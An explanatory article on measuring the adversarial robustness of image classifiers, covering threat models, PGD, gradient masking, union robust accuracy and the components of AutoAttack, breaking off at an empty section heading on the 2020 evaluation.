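# Why robustness claims need a diverse attack suite: AutoAttack, spatial transformations and pixel-sparse attacks compared

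## What does a robustness number measure?

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within stated limits, so that the classifier gives the wrong label. The alteration can be too small for a person to see. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) made a photograph classifier fail by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. The usual measure of robustness is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack.

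Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, frog and truck. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists a network with ordinary training that correctly labels 94.78% of the unaltered CIFAR-10 test images and 0.0% of them under attack. The top-ranked network, described in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), scores 93.68% on unaltered images and 73.71% under attack. The 73.71% depends on which alterations the test allows and how well the attack searched among them.

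### What the attacker may do

These rules are called a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) divides it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). Knowledge separates white-box attacks, in which the attacker has access to the model's internals and uses them to compute its gradients, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker can only submit images and observe the outputs. Those outputs may be all the class probabilities or just the predicted label. Carlini and colleagues advise assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, as cryptographers do when they publish an algorithm and keep only the key secret.

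Capabilities need a limit, since otherwise the attacker could paste a truck over the cat. For images the limit is usually a distance. To a computer, a CIFAR-10 image is a list of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each), commonly on a scale from 0 to 1. Write δ for the list of changes that the attacker adds. The p-norm measures its size:

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

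Four distances are in common use:

- L-infinity, the limit of the formula as p grows, is the largest change to any single number. Picture a faint film of noise over the whole image.
- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance. Picture a smudge that may be strong in one patch as long as it is weak elsewhere.
- L1 is the sum of the absolute changes. Picture a fixed amount of ink, which the attacker can spread thin or pour onto a few spots.
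- L0 is a count of the changed pixels, however large each change. Picture a handful of bright specks on an otherwise clean photograph.

L0 is not a true norm, and changes to a colour image can be counted in more than one way. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colour values differs.

The budget is the largest perturbation the threat model permits. For L-infinity on CIFAR-10, the convention is 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so each value may move up or down by up to eight steps, about 3% of the range. Conventions vary by data set. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) used 0.3 for the handwritten digits of MNIST and 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet.

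Robust accuracy means very little without the attack budget at which it was measured. Carlini and colleagues point out that at an L-infinity budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square, so no classifier can do better than guessing. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), a paper on attack ensembles, argues for reporting a curve of the share of images still classified correctly as the budget grows, and treats the usual single figure as one point on that curve.

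Even a limit of 8/255 may let the attacker change images somewhat too much. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people CIFAR-10 images that an attack had altered to fool their best network, and estimated that the original label no longer fits roughly 10% of the attacked data. If they are right, a sensible ceiling for robust accuracy is nearer 90% than 100%. However, their human study was small, and images altered to fool robust networks tend to confuse people more than images altered to fool ordinary networks.

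The L-infinity and L2 budgets each permit images that the other forbids, so neither is simply a stricter version of the other. Croce and Hein's L2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. An attacker who moves all 3,072 numbers in an image by 8/255 stays within the L-infinity budget but covers an L2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. An attacker who uses the entire L2 budget on a single number can move it by half its range, about sixteen times the L-infinity limit.

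### How an attack searches

Most white-box attacks start from the loss, the quantity that training pushes down: it is high when the classifier gives the true label a low probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image shows, for each of the 3,072 numbers, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every number by the full budget in the harmful direction, once. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack, and for L-infinity it reads

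$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)$$

Here x^t is the image after t steps, y its true label, θ the network's weights, L the loss and α the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, so every pixel value moves by exactly α. The projection Π then moves any value outside the budget back to the nearest permitted value. The search usually begins at a random point within the budget.

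The same machinery serves as a defence. Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples generated during training, and Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with two layers:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

The set S contains every permitted change. The inner maximum is the attack, which searches for the most harmful change to each image. The outer minimum is ordinary training, which adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images. In practice, PGD approximates the inner maximum. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, both on the 0–255 scale. The network at the top of RobustBench was trained with the same method at far greater scale, using ten PGD steps per training image and 300 million synthetic images.

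### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

The measured figure is distinct from the true robust accuracy, which *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) defines as the share of test images for which no permitted change causes an error. Leaving the image alone is one of the permitted changes, so an image that the classifier already gets wrong counts as a failure, and robust accuracy can never exceed accuracy on unaltered images.

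Nobody can check the definition by testing every permitted image. If colour values are whole numbers, a budget of 8/255 allows up to 17 settings for each of an image's 3,072 values, so the number of permitted images can have almost 3,800 digits. Random sampling is hardly better. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. Evaluators therefore use a directed search.

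An adversarial example proves that the classifier is not robust on that image, because anyone can run the classifier on the example and see the error. When an attack finds nothing, however, the image may still have adversarial examples that the attack missed. Measured robust accuracy counts these missed cases along with the truly robust images, so it is always at least as high as the true robust accuracy.

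Mądry and colleagues' results show how loose the bound can be. One of their CIFAR-10 networks scored 87.3% on unaltered images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty steps. The network and the budget stayed the same, so the scores under attack fell only because the search improved. All three are valid upper bounds, but the 45.8% makes the other two redundant.

The true robust accuracy of a small network can be computed exactly. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, translated an MNIST classifier into linear and integer constraints and used a solver to check every test image for adversarial examples at an L-infinity budget of 0.1. The solver found one for 4.38% of the images and proved that none exists for the rest, so the true robust accuracy was 95.62%. Across the MNIST and CIFAR-10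 networks they tested, their method also found more adversarial examples than a strong gradient attack did, which is direct evidence that gradient searches miss some.

In certification, a verifier tries to prove for each image that no permitted change causes an error, and the share of images with a proof is a lower bound on the true value. This can come close to the upper bound from attacks. One network on RobustBench has 32.24% proven accuracy and 32.64% accuracy under attack, but it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) also note in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* that networks from adversarial training are generally hard to certify.

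For most networks of interest, then, the practical way to get closer to the truth is to lower the upper bound, and running several attacks helps if the counting is right. Suppose attack A breaks images 1 to 4 out of ten, and attack B breaks images 4 to 6. Robust accuracy is 60% under A and 70% under B. But six of the ten images have a known adversarial example, and only 40% survive both. This is union robust accuracy, the share of test images that survive every attack in a set, image by image. If c_a(x) is 1 when the classifier is still right on image x after attack a, and 0 otherwise, then over N test images

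$$\text{union robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_a \, c_a(x_i)$$

The minimum is inside the sum, so it is taken separately for each input. Moving it outside would give the score under the single most successful attack, which is always equal or higher. Averaging the separate scores gives a different number (65% in the example), which is not the tightest bound the evidence supports.

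Taking the union of several attacks lowers measured robustness more on some defences than on others. On one CIFAR-10 defence that Croce and Hein tested with four attacks, the most successful attack left 20.44% of images correctly classified and the union left 18.50%, so nearly two images in every hundred were misclassified only under attacks that did worse overall. On a network from Mądry and colleagues, the most successful of the same four attacks left 44.28% and the union left 44.04%. Carlini and colleagues say that the strongest single attack often comes very close to the union, but they still recommend the image-by-image count, which requires no further attack runs.

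### Search failure and narrow threat models

A high robust accuracy can mislead in two quite different ways.

One reason a robustness number can be wrong is search failure, where the attack misses adversarial examples that exist within the budget. The attack may have taken too few steps, or the model may have gradient masking, which makes its gradients useless to an attack without removing the adversarial examples. The number then overstates the model's robustness even within the tested budget.

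The other problem is a narrow threat model. Even if an attack finds every failure the threat model allows, and the robustness number is exactly right, the classifier can still fail under changes the threat model excludes. For example, a person would barely notice if a photograph were shifted sideways by one pixel. But where a black region meets a white one, the shift changes some pixel values by their full range, almost 32 times the L-infinity budget of 8/255. An attack limited to that budget can't test such a shift, however long it runs, and it can't test turning a single black pixel white either.

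Tjeng and colleagues' digit classifier shows that the two problems are separate. A solver settled every image, so search failure doesn't affect its 95.62% robustness score, but that score doesn't measure how the classifier performs when someone tilts the digits or blots out a few pixels.

Search failure and a narrow threat model need different remedies. Adding attacks from the same family, meaning attacks that make the same kind of change, helps against search failure, but only if they search differently. Carlini and colleagues, for example, warn against pairing PGD with the basic iterative method, which is nearly identical apart from PGD's random start. Only attacks from other families, such as spatial shifts or large changes to a few pixels, help against a narrow threat model. A dozen L-infinity attacks don't test robustness to rotation, and one weak attack from each of five families can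 leave a search failure in all five.

Union robust accuracy over attacks of one family gives a tighter bound on robustness under that family's threat model. When the attacks come from several families, it bounds robustness to an attacker who can choose the kind of change separately for each image. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, define this attacker formally and consider it the more natural one for security. *RAMP* (2024), a method for training against several norms at once, uses union accuracy as its main metric.

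The distinction also determines what refutes a claim. If a paper claims its defence is robust to L2 changes up to 1.5, an adversarial example with a small L-infinity norm but an L2 norm above 1.5 is worth knowing about, but in Carlini and colleagues' view it does not break the defence. They call norm-bounded threat models "highly limited" but still defend them, arguing that a classifier that fails against small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings too. That seems right, and it makes a low score more informative than a high one.

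Widening the threat model has no natural stopping point, because a classifier that withstands every attack family in a suite can still fail against two of them combined. Tramèr and Boneh studied an attacker who combines L-infinity noise with a rotation, each on a reduced budget. They proved that, for a simple linear classifier, this attacker causes more errors than one who must choose either noise or rotation for each image, and they observed the same effect in neural networks.

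## Why does a single attack overstate robustness?

A search such as PGD can fail to find an adversarial example because the evaluator set it up badly or because the gradient gives no useful direction. Either can happen even when the network has an adversarial example for every image in the test set.

### Step size, iterations and plateaus

No single step size for PGD suits every network. If the step is very small, the search ends before it has crossed the permitted region, so twenty steps of 0.1/255 cover only a quarter of a budget of 8/255. If the step is large, the search can repeatedly step over a small region of misclassified images. Croce and Hein ran PGD on 43 published networks with 100 iterations, five random starting points per image, and a step of a tenth, a quarter or twice the budget. On a CIFAR-10 network by Shafahi and colleagues, robust accuracy was 44.45% with the smallest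 step and 48.83% with the largest. On one by Zhang and Wang, it was 67.38% with the smallest step and 57.31% with the largest. An evaluator who had chosen either step in advance would have overstated the robustness of one of these networks.

Stopping an attack too early also overstates robustness. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) reran the evaluation of a defence that combines several networks trained to differ from one another. Its inventors had tested it with ten steps of PGD. On a sample of 100 images, robust accuracy was 48% after ten steps and 0% after a hundred.

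Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of iterations to check whether the attack succeeds on more images. They expect white-box attacks at 8/255 to converge within 100 or 1,000 iterations, though they know of a case that needed a million. A network trained with *MemLoss*, a 2025 adversarial training method, passes this check, with 52.23% robust accuracy after 40 steps of PGD and 52.10% after 1,000.

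A search can stop improving without having found the worst case, because the loss can level off at one point while higher values exist elsewhere in the permitted region. Croce and Hein ran fixed-step PGD on networks from two well-known adversarial training methods and found that the loss flattened after a few iterations, below the level that a better search reached. Extremely small steps delayed the plateau but didn't improve the results. They attribute the problem to PGD's design, which ignores how many iterations remain and whether the loss is still rising. Their replacement, APGD, adjusts its own step size.

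An attack can also find an adversarial example and then discard it. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in the four most-used attack libraries returned the last image the search reached, even when only an earlier one had fooled the classifier. Against a defence that randomly transforms its inputs, this bug discarded a valid adversarial example for 33% of the images.

### Gradient masking

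More iterations don't help if the gradient is useless. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) classified the ways a defence can cause this. They called the result "obfuscated gradients", a special case of gradient masking in which the defence's design makes the masking unavoidable.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because part of the model has no usable derivative or because the arithmetic is unstable. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones, so with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. A larger change flips some of the digits and can still change the predicted label.

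Random gradients come from defences that randomise classification, for instance by resizing the image to a random size or switching off random parts of the network. An attacker who computes the gradient once learns which change would harm classification under that one random draw, but the next draw will be different.

Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence runs a long chain of computation before it classifies. PixelDefend, for example, uses a generative model to rebuild the image into a more probable one. The gradient through such a chain is a product of many factors, so it can shrink to almost nothing or become extremely large.

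Athalye and colleagues bypassed each form. For a step with no usable derivative, they ran the defence unchanged to get its output and used a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. For a randomised defence, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. For long chains of computation, they either used the smooth approximation or rewrote the problem in variables whose gradients don't vanish or explode.

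### How large logits erase the gradient

Masking also occurs in networks with no unusual parts, through the loss that most attacks use. A classifier's last layer produces one score per class, called a logit, and the highest logit decides the label. Write z_i for the logit of class i. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class y:

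$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad \mathrm{CE} = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Differentiating with respect to the image x gives

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \,\nabla_x z_i$$

The probabilities sum to 1, so 1 − p_y equals the sum of all the other p_i, and the two terms combine:

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \,\nabla_x (z_i - z_y)$$

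Each term in this sum is the direction that raises a wrong class's score relative to the true class's, weighted by the wrong class's probability. If the network assigns the true class a probability close to one, all the weights are close to zero.

Now multiply every logit by a constant c greater than 1. The highest logit is still the highest, so every decision on every image stays the same, and so do all the adversarial examples. The gradient becomes

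$$c \sum_{i \neq y} p_i^{(c)} \,\nabla_x (z_i - z_y), \qquad p_i^{(c)} \le e^{-c\,(z_y - z_i)}$$

When the classifier is correct, z_y exceeds every other logit. As c increases, the exponential therefore shrinks faster than c grows, and the gradient goes to zero.

This would hardly matter with exact arithmetic, since PGD for L-infinity uses only the sign of each gradient entry. But computers usually store these numbers in single precision, which has no positive values below about 10⁻⁴⁵. Suppose the true class leads the runner-up by 5. The runner-up's weight is then at most e⁻⁵, or about 0.007. Multiplying by 100 raises the lead to 500 and shrinks the weight to about 10⁻²¹⁷, which the computer stores as zero. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD leaves the image unchanged.

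Rounding distorts the gradient earlier. Single precision keeps about seven significant digits, so once the lead passes roughly 17, the computer stores p_y as exactly 1. The first term of the gradient then becomes zero while the others remain, so the gradient points in the wrong direction. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, identify underflow (a number too small to store) and rounding as key reasons why PGD with cross-entropy overstates robustness. In their analysis, the error depends on the gap between the two largest logits.

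Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. They divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and each time ran 100 iterations of PGD on 1,000 test images with an L-infinity budget of 0.031. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was exactly zero, so the attack found few adversarial examples. Dividing the logits restored the gradient and gave a much lower, more accurate estimate of robust accuracy. Any adversarial example for the rescaled network also fools the original, because the two make identical decisions.

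Croce and Hein's other tests on the same network show how large the error was. The network labels 81.30% of unaltered images correctly. Under PGD on the cross-entropy loss, it still labeled 78.94% correctly, and that figure was identical for all three step sizes, with or without momentum (a term that carries part of each step over into the next). An evaluator who saw the same figure under every setting might well have taken it as proof of convergence. When Croce and Hein replaced cross-entropy with a loss from Carlini and Wagner, the highest wrong logit minus the true one, accuracy under PGD was between 40% and 43%. This loss contains no exponentials, but it still grows and shrinks with the logits, so they designed the DLR loss, which doesn't. Atzmon and colleagues had reported 43.17%, not the inflated figure.

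### The defences that fell in 2018

Athalye and colleagues examined nine papers that the machine-learning conference ICLR had accepted for 2018. They chose papers that argued for robustness to white-box attacks and left out those offering proofs. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. By their count they broke six of the seven completely and one partly, each time within the threat model that the original paper had set. For four of the seven, the accuracy before and after was:

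| Defence | Source of the masking | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy under Athalye and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | Step function | 80% | 30% |
| Transformations such as JPEG compression and image quilting (ImageNet) | Steps without a derivative, some of them random | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | Randomness | 32.8% | 0% |
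| PixelDefend (CIFAR-10) | Long chain of computation | 46% | 9% |

Adversarial training alone kept about 50% accuracy at the same budget, and adding thermometer encoding lowered that by some 20 points. Athalye and colleagues argue that the encoded network did worse because it had trained against a comparatively weak attack and never adapted to a stronger one.

Several of the original evaluations left out the attack that would have broken the defence, though none was obviously careless. One team tested a randomised network with a single gradient step, computed from a single random draw. The team that proposed random resizing considered an attack over a larger set of random patterns but dismissed it as "computationally impossible", yet averaging over random draws made such an attack work.

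Athalye and colleagues partially broke one defence, Defense-GAN, which still classified 55% of the handwritten digits correctly. They could not reduce the robustness claimed for the two defences that did not rely on masking, both of which used adversarial training. One of these, the method of Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy.

### Warning signs of a failed attack

Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs for evaluators, all of them results that a properly working search could not produce.

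- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one. The iterative attack has more chances to find an error, so it has probably become stuck.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one. The white-box attacker knows everything that the black-box attacker knows, plus the gradients.
- Accuracy stays above zero at an unlimited budget. The attacker could simply replace the image with one from another class.
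- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed. Athalye and colleagues have in mind 100,000 or more random points per image.
- A larger budget does not produce more errors, although it permits everything that the smaller one did.

Thermometer encoding showed the second symptom in its inventors' own results. Adversarial examples made on a different network cut its accuracy to 67%, while their white-box attack left 80%. The defence by Xiao and colleagues shows the same symptom. Croce and Hein's most successful attack on it, a black-box attack based on random search, left 20.44% accuracy, while the best of the three gradient-based attacks left 32.34%. Carlini and colleagues recommend also comparing attacks image by image, because a black-box attack can break images that the white-box attack could not, even when the averages look normal.

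Comparing white-box and black-box results can miss a weak defence, because defences can also mislead black-box attacks. Many of these attacks look for changes that lower the score of the true class. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) describes a defence that multiplies the logits by a new random number for each query. The predicted label stays the same, but the scores vary so much that the attacker can't tell whether a change to the image helped. If the white-box attack is failing for some other reason, the failure of a black-box attack doesn't show that the model is robust.

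An unlimited budget tests the search more directly, but the result is harder to interpret. Pintor and colleagues tried this with APGD on six respected defences, using ten images for each network. The attack failed on two to five of the ten images for five of the defences, and on all ten for the sixth. Their conclusion that all six published evaluations are unreliable seems too strong. The failures prove that the search can get stuck on these networks, but a search that fails far from the original image may still work well within 8/255. Ten images are also too few to estimate the error in any published score.

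### Do these failures persist?

A single attack can overstate robustness even on networks that nobody had tried to defend. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained classifiers to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. On three convolutional networks with ordinary training, PGD and APGD failed to bring accuracy to zero even with unlimited changes, because numerical instability made the computed gradients zero. A DLR loss modified for two classes overcame the problem. As far as Mahmood and colleagues know, every earlier example of gradient masking had come from a defence.

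The derivation above suggests why an undefended network might behave this way. Once a network classifies its training images correctly, it can lower its loss further just by making its logits larger, and blank and filled bubbles are so easy to tell apart that training can make them much larger. An evaluator who relied on PGD would have judged these networks fairly safe. Mahmood and colleagues point out that in some elections an attack that succeeds 5% of the time could change the winner.

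Older forms of gradient masking have reappeared in new kinds of defence. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and rebuild an image before classifying it, to try to remove the attacker's changes. Under 400 steps of PGD with a large budget, every model failed except Hyperprior. The paper attributes Hyperprior's apparent robustness to gradient masking, an application of the unlimited-budget test. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, reports incorrect gradients in evaluations of defences that clean images with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. It also cites work that found masking in TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, under certain training settings. The review rates the problem as "still evolving" and finds no single procedure that covers all types of model.

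Some researchers have looked for better evidence of robustness in the path an attack takes. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded every step of PGD on small networks that classify pictures of clothing. Two of the networks were adversarially trained, one with a budget of 0.1 and the other with 0.2. Their average loss curves looked alike and ended 0.052 apart. Yet under attack with a budget of 0.2, the first network kept 8.35% robust accuracy and the second 68.24%. Durgule concludes that a smooth loss curve is weak evidence of robustness.

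The conclusion is sensible, but this comparison is weak evidence for it. Durgule recorded the curves at a budget of 0.1, where the two networks have similar scores (72.98% and 75.26%), so similar curves are expected. The Atzmon network is better evidence, because a search whose gradient is zero also produces a perfectly smooth curve. Durgule infers from the loss levelling off that 20 steps were enough, but that inference fails on the Atzmon network.

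The study also measured how closely the attack's gradients at the first step matched those at the next. For the network trained at 0.1, the average cosine similarity was 0.758 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). For the network trained at 0.2, it was only 0.198. Durgule suggests that the attack was crossing a flatter region before it found a good direction. The unstable directions could equally be a mild form of masking, in which case 68.24% is too high. The study used only PGD, so its data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

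## How does AutoAttack work, and what did it find?

AutoAttack is a fixed sequence of four attacks that Croce and Hein published in 2020 so that evaluators would no longer have to pick step sizes, losses and restarts for each new defence. Two of the four are versions of APGD, their self-adjusting replacement for PGD. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses the classifier's decision boundary, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail to make the classifier mislabel it. The result is therefore robust accuracy against the union of the four attacks, which share one threat model. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence.

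### APGD

Standard PGD takes steps of the same size from start to finish. APGD starts with large steps, to explore the permitted region, and shortens them when progress stalls. Write α_t for the step size at iteration t. For L-infinity, one iteration is

$$u^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha_t \,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\big)$$

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \mu\,(u^{t+1} - x^t) + (1-\mu)(x^t - x^{t-1})\big), \qquad \mu = 0.75$$

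The first line is an ordinary PGD step to a provisional point u. The second line moves three quarters of the way to u and adds a quarter of the previous move. This momentum steadies the search early on, when the steps are large. The first step size is twice the budget, enough to move a pixel value from one end of its permitted range to the other.

APGD reviews the step size only at preset checkpoints. The first comes after 22% of the iterations, and the gaps then shrink by three percentage points at a time, down to a minimum of 6%. In a run of 100 iterations the checkpoints fall at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each one, APGD halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

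- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. At the first checkpoint, for example, at least 17 of the 22 steps must have raised it.
- APGD kept the step size at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

The second condition detects cycles. A search that repeatedly climbs slightly for three steps and then falls back passes the first test but makes no overall progress.

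After each halving, the search restarts from the best point it has found. Smaller steps explore a smaller neighbourhood, so it makes sense to take them around the most promising image. With a budget of 8/255, seven halvings reduce the step from 16/255 to an eighth of 1/255.

Because the checkpoints are set as fractions of the total number of iterations, a longer run also spends more iterations exploring. Croce and Hein ran APGD on four adversarially trained networks, using between 25 and 1,000 iterations. In longer runs, the loss rose more slowly at first but ended higher.

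APGD consistently lowered robust accuracy more than PGD did, but only modestly. Croce and Hein compared APGD with six variants of PGD on 43 networks, and APGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks with the cross-entropy loss, 37 with Carlini and Wagner's loss and 35 with the DLR loss. With cross-entropy, robust accuracy averaged 54.00% under APGD and 54.84% under the PGD variant that most often did best. Switching APGD from cross-entropy to DLR lowered the average to 48.53%, so the loss mattered much more than the step-size rule.

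### The DLR loss

Cross-entropy fails on networks with large logits because its gradient vanishes. Croce and Hein designed the difference of logits ratio (DLR) so that the scale of the logits cancels out:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = \frac{\max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. If the true class has a logit of 10 and the others have 5, 3 and 1, the loss is −5/7, or about −0.71. Multiplying every logit by 100 gives −500/700, which is the same. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the loss either, because the numerator and denominator are both differences. Because rescaling the logits doesn't change the loss at any image, it doesn't change the gradient with respect to the image.

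The denominator uses the third-highest logit because, with the second-highest, the loss would equal −1 for every correctly classified image and the search would have no gradient to follow. With the third-highest, the loss lies between −1 and 0 while the classifier is right and turns positive once it is wrong. It also favours images on which one wrong class has a logit close to the true class's and the other classes have much lower ones. The loss needs at least three classes, so Mahmood and colleagues had to modify it for their two-class ballots.

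AutoAttack uses a targeted form, which aims at one chosen wrong class t:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t(x,y) = \frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)})}$$

The denominator has changed because t may be the third-ranked class. With the original denominator, the loss would be stuck at −1 again in that case.

AutoAttack repeats the search with each of the nine highest-logit wrong classes as the target, which on CIFAR-10 means every wrong class. On the CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet networks in the study, this targeted version did better than the untargeted one in 35 of 36 cases. On a network by Kim and Wang, robust accuracy was 48.41% under the untargeted version and 35.93% under the targeted one. The comparison slightly favours the targeted version, which had nine runs per image against five, but four more untargeted runs seem unlikely to explain a 12-point gap.

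### FAB

APGD looks for any error within the budget. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) introduced an attack that instead looks for the error closest to the original image.

FAB treats the classifier as if it were linear near the current image. Under that assumption, the boundary between the true class y and another class l is a flat surface, and the distance to it is

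$$d_l = \frac{|z_l(x) - z_y(x)|}{\|\nabla z_l(x) - \nabla z_y(x)\|_q}, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1$$

For L-infinity, q is 1, so the denominator is the sum of the absolute gradient entries. Suppose the true class leads by 5 and that sum is 200. Moving every pixel value by 5/200, or 0.025, in the right direction would close the gap. That change is within the usual budget of 8/255 (about 0.031).

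In its original form, FAB picks the class with the nearest boundary and computes two points on a flat approximation of that boundary, the one closest to the current image and the one closest to the original. Both must be valid images, with every value between 0 and 1. The next image is a weighted average of the two points. On CIFAR-10, Croce and Hein capped the weight on the second point at 10%, which is enough to keep the search near the original. They also made each step overshoot by 5% to help it cross the true, curved boundary.

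Whenever the classifier makes an error, FAB records the image if it is the closest to the original so far, moves a tenth of the way back towards the original, and continues from there. The search therefore follows the decision boundary towards the original, finding smaller and smaller changes that cause an error. At the end, a few steps of a modified binary search reduce the smallest change further.

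One run of FAB gives the smallest change it found for each image, so the evaluator can compute robust accuracy at any budget. PGD needs a separate run for each budget. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with 100 restarts for both attacks, FAB took 12,093 seconds to cover five budgets and PGD took 31,900.

Rescaling the logits doesn't affect FAB, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator of the distance formula by the same constant. FAB still needs an informative gradient, and it didn't always beat PGD. On a reduced version of ImageNet, PGD left slightly lower average accuracy than FAB for L-infinity (26.91% against 27.83%) and for L2.

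The original form of FAB needs the gradient of every class's logit at each iteration, which takes a lot of computation with ImageNet's thousand classes. AutoAttack therefore uses a targeted version that considers only the boundary between the true class and one target class. The attack still succeeds if the classifier picks a wrong class other than the target.

### Square Attack

Square Attack uses only the classifier's output scores. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) builds it on random search, a simple optimisation method that proposes a random change and keeps it only if the result improves. Here, a change is an improvement if it lowers the true class's score minus the highest wrong score. Multiplying all the scores by a fixed positive constant doesn't alter which changes lower this difference, so the attack doesn't depend on the scale of the logits.

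The L-infinity version begins by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, it shifts each colour value up or down at random by the full budget. The attack then repeatedly picks a square at a random position and sets each colour value inside it to the original plus or minus the budget, with one random sign per colour for the whole square. Almost every value therefore stays at the edge of its permitted range, which is where successful L-infinity attacks usually put it.

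The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. With AutoAttack's settings, they start at 29 pixels wide on a CIFAR-10 image and finish at 4. The schedule was written for 10,000 queries, but AutoAttack stops at 5,000, so the attack never reaches the smallest squares.

Square Attack changes squares of pixels because convolutional networks process an image through small filters, each covering a patch of, say, 3 by 3 pixels. A change affects a filter most when it fills the whole patch. Sixteen changed pixels contain four complete 3-by-3 patches if arranged as a 4-by-4 square, but none if arranged as a 2-by-8 strip. Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that, for any given number of pixels, an approximately square shape contains the largest number of complete patches.

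Their experiments support the argument. On an ordinary ImageNet network, finding an error took 401 queries on average when changing scattered pixels with independent signs, but 73 when changing squares with one sign per colour. The stripes also help. On another network, the median was one query, so the stripes alone were enough for at least half of the images.

Square Attack is most useful where gradients are misleading. On an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against L-infinity attacks, PGD with 100 restarts left 36.0% accuracy at an L2 budget of 2.5, while one run of Square Attack left 2.4%. On an MNIST network trained with a defence called logit squeezing, PGD left 70.6% accuracy after one run and 5.0% after 10,000 restarts, while one run of Square Attack left 2.6%.

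### The fixed settings

AutoAttack runs its four attacks in a set order:

1. APGD with cross-entropy, one run of 100 iterations.
2. APGD with the targeted DLR loss, 100 iterations for each of nine target classes.
3. Targeted FAB, 100 iterations for each of nine target classes.
4. Square Attack, one run of 5,000 queries.

Croce and Hein used these settings for every data set, network and norm when they tested deterministic networks, and a modified version for randomised defences. Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. The order of the attacks affects the amount of computation but not the final set of broken images. An image that the first attack breaks needs little computation, but one that no attack breaks takes roughly 9,700 forward and backward passes through the network, more than half of them in Square Attack.

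### The 2020 evaluation

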